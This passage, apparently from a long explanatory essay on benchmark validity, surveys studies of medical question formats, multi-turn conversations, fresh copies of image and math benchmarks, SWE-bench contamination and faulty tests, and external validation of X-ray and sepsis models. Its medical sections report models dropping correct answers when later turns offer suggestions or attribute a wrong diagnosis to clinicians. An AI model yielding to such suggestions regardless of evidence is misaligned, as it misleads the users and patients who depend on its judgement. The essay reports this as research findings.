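The remaining 12 points or so could come from eliminating options. If the models still get right the 57.0% of diagnoses that they can give unaided, then with options they get 19.9 of the other 43.0 points, or 46%. A model that always ruled out two wrong options and picked at random between the last two would get 50%. So partial knowledge of the diseases, enough to exclude half the list, would explain the gap.

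This doesn't fit GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the seven. It scored about 94% with options and 76% without them across the study's five datasets, and guessing explains only about two of those 18 points. With options, it also correctly answered about three-quarters of the cases it had missed without them, more than it would have by choosing at random between two options. It must often have recognized a diagnosis it had not produced.

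A further experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-5-mini's accuracy without answer options was about 73% when it was free to abstain. Accuracy rose to 82.9% when a later message named the correct diagnosis and one wrong one, without giving new findings about the patient or saying how many doctors supported each diagnosis.

The scoring objection also applies here, but in this case the scoring errors make the gap between formats look smaller than it is. Where a simple text match failed, GPT-5-mini judged which of the hidden options, if any, matched a model's diagnosis. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of these decisions. They confirmed only 69% of the matches GPT-5-mini had accepted and found almost none that it had missed. Its judgments had raised the average score without options from 35% to 57%. If only 69% of that increase is valid, the true score is nearer 50%. This correction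 is rough because the sample is small.

The two formats differed in more than the answer options. The multiple-choice prompt required JSON and told the model to wait while findings arrived, and the open one did neither. Fang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning effort, which may have hurt it more when it had to produce a diagnosis without options to choose from. The gap also depended heavily on the cases. It was 14 points on questions from medical entrance exams and 35 on a set of public dermatology cases, where Qwen3-4B fell from 79% to 25%.

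### Exam questions made harder to guess

When models score lower after the answer options are removed, the unfamiliar format may not be the cause, because open questions are often harder for people too. This problem is easiest to see in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on about 26,000 exam questions altered in four ways.

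Two of the alterations concern questions with several correct parts. In the original exams, an option might read "statements 1 and 3 are correct". Lasik and colleagues removed these combined options, so a model had to list every correct statement or answer on its own. In a third group of questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". They turned the fourth group into open questions.

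On the first three kinds of alteration, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. Accuracy fell further for most of the other general models, including LLaMA-3.3-70B, which dropped from 67.1% to 22.9%. Lasik and colleagues conclude that standard scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct list. If a question has five statements, at least one of them correct, and offers five combinations to choose from, a guess succeeds 20% of the time. Without those options there are 31 possible combinations, and a guess succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right only 59% of the time. In the original format, a model with the same medical knowledge could often find the right combination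 from the two or three statements it was sure of. The original score may overstate the model's knowledge, but the new format is also a stricter test, so the fall reflects both effects.

Replacing the correct option with "None of the answers is correct" keeps the number of choices the same, but it favors models that tend to pick that option. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored nearly four points higher on the altered Polish questions than on the originals because it chose that option so readily. On the English versions of the exams, where it did not show this tendency, its score fell by 30 points.

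Qwen3.5-122B again had the best result on the open questions, averaging 63.1%. A language model judged the answers, and to check its grading, Lasik and colleagues asked physicians to grade a sample of 1,200 answers from four models. The physicians rejected 167 because the question was unclear or otherwise invalid, so removing the options had left some questions that nobody could grade fairly. Of the 743 answers that remained after further exclusions, the automatic judge accepted 270 and the physicians 220, so the judge was somewhat too lenient, as in ROUNDS.

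Lasik and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions for the unaltered exams. Earlier researchers had included a sample answer in the prompt, which some models tended to repeat. A simpler prompt, combined with a restriction on which characters most of the models could output, raised Meditron3-70B's score from 16.8% to 55.8%. The score of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, changed by less than one point. Here too, the large effect of format came mostly from getting a weaker model to return a usable letter.

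Memorization of the exams probably doesn't explain why performance falls on altered questions. Lasik and colleagues estimated how much six models had been exposed to exam editions from 2015, 2020 and 2026, and found no clear drop in exposure for the newest edition. Their method detects exposure to the questions, not the answers, so it can't completely rule out contamination.

### Cases turned into conversations

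In a real consultation, the doctor also has to find out the facts. CRAFT-MD, a 2025 framework, tests models in conversations with simulated patients. According to Fang and colleagues, models tested with it were also less accurate when they had to answer freely than when they chose among four options.

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separated the steps between an exam question and a consultation. They converted 1,387 exam and journal cases into records with 24 fields, such as symptoms and patient history, and physicians corrected the records. One language model played the patient and answered only from the record. The model under test received a few brief notes, could ask questions for up to 20 turns, and then had to commit to one diagnosis.

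Removing the answer options lowered models' scores by 10 to 26 points, and rewriting the case as a standard record lowered them by a few more. Moving from the full record to a conversation lowered scores by another 13 to 39 points. The table shows six of the 15 models. The last column is the share of the filled-in fields that the model uncovered by asking questions.

| Model | Accuracy with full record | Accuracy in conversation | Fields uncovered |
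|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 24.0% |

Phi-4 lost the fewest points only because its original accuracy was low. It kept about 60% of that accuracy, much the same share as Kimi-K2.5.

The last column shows that models had less information in conversation, so format alone doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. With the full record, a model sees every finding, but in conversation it uncovered at most 37% of the fields before making its diagnosis. It also had to choose good questions, a skill the original exam never tested. Uncovering more information didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 uncovered twice as much as Kimi-K2.5 but was right far less often,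 and for most models accuracy stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns.

In one part of the study, Mohamed and colleagues came close to holding content fixed by giving the simulated patient different personas, which described the same record in different ways. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated persona than with the most educated one. Some of this gap may still come from differences in content, because a vague patient gives fewer useful details unless the doctor asks for them.

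Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 difficult cases and averaged 48% in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12. The lowest-scoring physician, at 45%, scored well above the best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, at 32%. This is good evidence that the task was feasible and that the models were poor at it. The gap may be smaller on ordinary cases, because the benchmark rates difficulty by how uncertain language models are and how often they disagree, which selects cases that are hard for models in particular. Mohamed and colleagues also give no score for the physicians with the full record, so we can't tell whether moving to a conversation lowered their scores less than it lowered the models'.

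They then examined 943 failed consultations by three of the models. The model hedged or recommended further tests instead of naming a disease in 40% of them, never asked the decisive questions in 30%, and gave too broad a diagnosis in another 13%. The test counts hedging as an error, but a doctor who lacks the decisive finding may be right to hedge. A simulated patient who answers strictly from a record is also easier to interview than many real people, so trials with members of the public are needed.

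In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept the information fixed and spread only the answer options over several turns. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn suggests another wrong answer, and the model can keep its choice or switch. By the end it has seen the same options as in the ordinary single-turn question.

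On difficult cases from medical journals, accuracy fell by 29.4 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 16.8 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for GPT-5.2. The test is strict because a single switch to a wrong answer counts as failure, so a model that was right 95% of the time at each of three turns would finish at 86%. That makes GPT-5.2's small loss more impressive, and it suggests that results from small open models or older commercial ones may not apply to the strongest systems. Mehta's experiment also found a large difference between models, with a gap of 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026.

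GPT-5.2 did much worse when Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer and made "None of the above" the right choice. Its score fell another 29.5 points when they spread the wrong options over several turns, and GPT-4o's fell 50. When models abandoned "None of the above", they often switched to a correct suggestion at nearly the same rate as an incorrect one, which suggests that they were responding more to being given a suggestion than to whether it was correct.

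Fang and colleagues found a similar weakness with opinions. A message that attributed a wrong diagnosis to experienced clinicians lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 73% to 59%, and that of the medical model Med42-8B from 46% to 8%. Attributing the same diagnosis to neighbours with no medical training left GPT-5-mini's accuracy unchanged. The message changes more than the format, because a doctor's opinion is some evidence about a case and reasonably gets more weight than a neighbour's. But a model that follows that opinion in nearly every case is no longer using the findings it already had.

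## Fresh copies of old benchmarks

Other studies keep a benchmark's format but replace its questions, the reverse of the rewriting experiments. Researchers build a new test set using the original procedure and run existing models on it. Scores should stay the same, apart from sampling error. If they fall, either adaptive overfitting or contamination had inflated the old scores, or the new items differ from the old ones in some unintended way. Most of the disagreement about these studies is over which of these explains the drop.

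### New pictures for two image benchmarks

In the founding study, Recht and colleagues (2019) made fresh copies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and ships, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new pictures from the collection that had supplied the originals, matching the mix of search keywords within each category. Two graduate students on the team labelled the new pictures, a job that paid students had done for the original dataset.

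For ImageNet, the researchers gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it is called its selection frequency. For each category, the researchers estimated how selection frequencies varied among the old pictures, then chose ten new pictures with a similar spread.

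The table shows some of the models they tested, with accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
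| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. Straight lines summarize the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

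Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point gained on the new one. This counts against adaptive overfitting, which should have shrunk the advantage of the later, more heavily tuned models on the new test. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test and by 28.2 points on the new one. If half of the old lead had come from selecting models that happened to suit the old pictures, the new lead would have been about 13 points.

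Recht and colleagues note that this argument misses one form of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, all the scores would drop equally on the new test set, and the slope would not reveal the overfitting.

They also conclude that more accurate models are more robust, but this depends on how robustness is measured. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features, the weakest method, nearly doubled. Their explanation of the straight lines suggests a better measure. In this explanation, each picture has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer follows a cumulative normal curve in the difference between them. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount, every model moves down the curve by the same number of standard deviations. Accuracy then falls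 by only a few points for models near 100% and by many for models in the middle.

All seven CIFAR-10 models in the study's main table dropped by 0.42 to 0.47 standard deviations. The steep slope on CIFAR-10 is therefore expected if the new pictures were harder by the same amount for every model. On ImageNet, AlexNet dropped by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. The difference amounts to one or two points of accuracy, so PNASNet, the later model, overfit at most slightly more than AlexNet.

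### How much harder the new pictures were

Recht and colleagues suspected that the choice of pictures had caused the drop, so they made two more versions of the ImageNet copy from the same pool. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on pictures with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and rose by 2 points on the most frequently selected pictures, which averaged 0.93. All three versions had correct labels, but accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

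This still left a puzzle, because the main copy had an average selection frequency of 0.73 and the original 0.71, so by that measure the new pictures should have been slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the measure was misleading. They explain the error with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins match the first pile on the recorded flips, but they will average five heads on the next ten.

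With only ten workers per picture, selection frequencies are similarly noisy. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most unclear photographs, while the new pool from Flickr still contained many. Among pictures that eight workers in ten had marked, a new one was therefore more likely than an old one to be an unclear picture with a high count by chance. In a simple model, the chosen pictures are a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. With Engstrom and colleagues' illustrative values, the intended distribution's share of the mixture is n/(n + 4) for n workers, which is 71% for 10 workers and 91% for 40.

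Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture. The old pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new pictures were less clear. Both figures are higher than before, partly because the second study screened its workers. But the original data show the bias too. When they rebuilt the copy using only five of the original judgements per picture, which adds noise, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected.

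Weighting the new pictures to match the old ones on the new measurements cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements were still slightly noisy, and two ways of correcting for this reduced the gap to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues prefer the 3.6-point estimate, which is accurate to within plus or minus 1.5 points. The two corrections rest on different assumptions, so their rough agreement is good evidence that most of the drop came from the new pictures being harder. The remaining 3.6 points combine any effect of adaptive overfitting with the effects of every other difference between the two sets.

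Even with the correction, the classifiers misread correctly labelled photographs, and anyone whose own photographs are equally unclear should expect the lower score. The correction applies only to ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a small test by Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, even on those that were hardest for the models.

### Rankings carry over, scores do not

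Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from work of this kind that model rankings mostly carry over from one dataset to another, but scores do not, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore considers rankings, not scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the well-known network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

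Model rankings are less stable after a change of format. LayoutLMv3 came second of four models on familiar form templates and last on an unseen one. ImageNot also compared designs that had all trained on the same images, whereas developers of language models each use different data, which they rarely disclose. Hardt compares this to an exam in which some students have practised on similar questions, so a weaker student may finish first. By October 2026, he considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

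The table uses scores from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) to show how far the old rule still holds in coding. Cognition, which sells coding agents, made the two SWE models and runs FrontierCode.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | ProgramBench | SWE-Atlas QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | 65.2 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
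| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 73.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| SWE-2 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9 | 59.7 | 31.5 | 70.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first or second on every benchmark, but the order of the other models changes from one benchmark to the next. GPT-6.2 Sol is first on ProgramBench and last on SWE-Atlas QA. SWE-2.1 beats Kimi K3.1 by 21 points on Cognition's own benchmark but loses to it by 10 on Terminal-Bench. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the benchmarks test different coding skills. Still, a buyer who used a single ranking to choose between SWE-2.1 and Kimi K3.1 could easily pick the wrong one for their work.

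Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, to equalize their preparation for the task. This makes sense for researchers who want to know which model learns best, but it is less useful to customers, who will get the model as the developer prepared it.

Combining many tasks into one ranking also lets a weak new model change the order of the existing ones, a problem Hardt traces to the theory of voting. Say model A beats model B on the first of two tasks and loses to it on the second, so both have an average place of 1.5. Then a weak model C enters and finishes last on the first task but between B and A on the second. A's average place becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.5, so B now leads.

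### Newly written school mathematics

In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, built GSM1k, a fresh copy of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. People wrote its roughly 1,200 problems from scratch, without help from language models, whereas GSM-Symbolic put new names and numbers into old problems. The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

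Some model families, notably Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. The largest drop was about 8 points in the final version of the study. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Sampling error can produce a gap of three or four points between tests of this size, so only larger drops, or a pattern that recurs across a family, are good evidence of a real difference.

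This differs from the ImageNet result, where a harder set of pictures lowered every model's score by a similar amount. If GSM1k had just been harder, the strong and weak families should both have dropped. The researchers also found that models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop more, as one would expect from contamination. The correlation was moderate, and these models still solved many of the new problems, so they were not relying only on memorized answers.

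A steady score is weaker evidence than a drop, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that near copies in the training data can raise scores on new questions too. The results here also cover models from 2024 and earlier, and school arithmetic no longer challenges the leading models.

### Remembered repairs and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a more recent case, is a selection of 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a repair. The repair passes if it satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the selection in August 2024, after three software engineers checked each problem, and leading AI developers soon reported their scores on it.

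OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests called a function by the name "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

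The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, but even if the other 362 have no faults, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That is well above the error rate of 5% to 10% given in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room for genuine improvement.

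Some models passed faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to GPT-5.2's score.

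OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce parts of some original repairs, in some cases word for word. GPT-5 had access to the correct repair while asking, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The reproduced repairs are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. That is plausible, but the company did not publish how many problems each model had memorized or a score with those problems removed.

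*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) compared models' performance on projects inside and outside the benchmark. The models saw only a description of a fault, not the project's code, and had to name the file that contained it. The best model was right 76% of the time on the benchmark's projects, while the best result on other projects was 53%. A model can often guess a file's name from the description, as the 53% shows, but the gap suggests that the models knew the benchmark's projects unusually well. Those projects are also popular, so the models may have learned their layout from ordinary code and discussion without seeing the test problems.

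OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. It had found fewer signs of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The new problems had reduced contamination but had not made the tests more reliable. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra argues that every published ranking should have an audit trail that includes the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the problems.

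### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the code

Tests can also be too lenient. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They approved only 68% of the human-written repairs, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

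Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, and maintainers would not have accepted about half of the repairs that had passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to repairs that did not fix the fault. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

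METR also found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid repairs. Maintainers reviewed failed repairs for 27 problems and found a valid repair in only one case. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and OpenAI had deliberately picked the problems most likely to be faulty.

The FrontierCode benchmark grades solutions by project maintainers' standards. For its first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They listed the conditions under which they would refuse a change. A solution that meets any of these conditions scores zero, while other solutions earn points for further qualities such as readability. A language model adapts some of the tests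 to the names a solution uses, so that correct work isn't rejected over a function's name.

One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used everywhere in the project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. One maintainer could reasonably object, while another might have accepted the code and corrected it, so the score measures agreement with particular maintainers as well as skill.

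Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more conditions for refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. The scale is strict, and the score doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the model's changes.

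Cognition also tested eight models on both versions, and they scored 9 to 27 points lower on the new one. The drop doesn't show whether the old version was contaminated, because the new tasks are harder by design. The rankings are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra kept the top two places, while Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, another company's model, with reinforcement learning. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, while Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28. The extra training may have suited tasks like the earlier ones, or it may have added little that helps with larger changes, and the scores fit either explanation.

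Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, as SWE-bench Verified's tasks did. But this prevents outsiders from auditing the tests, which is how OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified's tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info". Cognition could publish much of what Ganhotra asks for, including the results of its audits, without releasing the tasks.

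### A new test in the old format

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish two claims that people make from a benchmark score. The first, which they call internal validity, is that a model will do equally well on further items from the same distribution. The second, external validity, is that its performance will hold up when the benchmark changes in ways that shouldn't matter. A fresh copy tests the first claim well but can hardly test the second, because its makers try to change only the items.

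Passing a fresh copy of a benchmark shows that a model hasn't merely memorized the old items, but the model may still depend on the old layout. For example, a model that finds the monthly income by its place on the page would pass a test on 10,000 new applications in the current edition of the bank's form, just as Yudin's first model passed on new sums at character 0.

A newly written multiple-choice medical exam cannot measure how well a model would do without the answer options. FrontierCode's short, informal requests are closer to a programmer's daily work than the long specifications in many other benchmarks. But the model gets each task as a single written description and has to finish it alone, so the score does not measure how well it would do if a user explained the job over several messages.

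Researchers can separate the two effects by presenting the new items in both formats. Suppose the bank's model scores 98% on its old test set, 96% on new applications on the current form, and 80% on those same applications on the redesigned form. Replacing the applications then accounts for 2 points of the loss and changing the form for 16. With only the first two scores, the bank would have concluded that its model was ready for next year's forms.

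## Tests in other hospitals, populations and years

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or period that did not supply its training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has different patients, scanners and record-keeping from those behind the training data. External validation measures performance under real differences like these, so the score is directly relevant to the next hospital that uses the model. The makers of a new benchmark try to change only the test items, but in external validation several things have usually changed at once. This makes the cause of a drop in the score hard to establish.

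### X-rays that give away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

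The table gives each network's AUC (area under the curve) on images it had not trained on. AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on where users set the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
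|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined images, far above its score on either hospital alone. The difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals makes this possible. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the combined set. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, about 74% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. About 24% of the time both are from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. Together these come to 86%.

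Zech and colleagues contrast the network's internal score of 0.931 with its 0.815 in Indiana and conclude that it generalized poorly. But it scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, and about as high as those networks scored at their own hospitals. The shortcut seems to have inflated the internal score more than it harmed the diagnosis. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are uncertain by at least 0.07 in either direction.

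Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone. A network also distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the same kind of shortcut exists within one hospital.

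To test whether a model uses a cue that is available to it, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
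| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, which is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital to make their predictions. The Indiana scores are in exactly the reverse order. Indiana had so few cases that the differences among its scores could be due to chance, but the widening gap between the internal and Indiana scores is convincing.

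### Detectors of COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained such a network on the same kind of data. The 408 positive images came from a collection taken from scientific publications and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

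On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues then trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection. They expected fewer shortcuts because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region, but performance again fell sharply.

They ruled out two other explanations for the gap. Network size did not explain it, because simpler models had the same gap. Differences in labeling did not explain it either. Published figures tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, but the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

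DeGrave and colleagues then used three tests to look for the cues the network relied on. Maps of the regions that most affected the network's output often highlighted the left-right markers, printed arrows and image edges, as well as the lungs. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, changed the lungs but also added or removed markers. Finally, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is the strongest of the three tests because the patient's lungs stayed the same.

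DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. Their evidence does not fully support this, because some of the lost half of the performance may also have come from real signs, which the network had learned but could not recognize in differently processed images.

They also warn that any external validation can miss a shortcut that works in both collections. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will also do well at the new hospital.

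Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each trained to detect one specific shortcut. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the networks could not detect.

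A model's score can fall even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 model on X-rays of patients seen up to February 2021. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. The periods overlap, so time alone may not explain the fall.

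Radiology researchers still treat shortcuts as a problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes software that checks large collections of chest X-rays for features such as patient positioning and text on the image before anyone trains a model. According to the paper, adding more data does not necessarily help.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

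Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital-records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of the condition, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses logistic regression to convert a weighted sum of items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

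In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's internal documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, as Fierce Healthcare reported. At the hospital's alert level, a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

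Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals do before using the model, and had chosen a low alert level suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Epic added that the model would probably have found those 183 patients, who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The objection to the alert level is fair with regard to the number of false alarms, but a higher level would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the level chosen.

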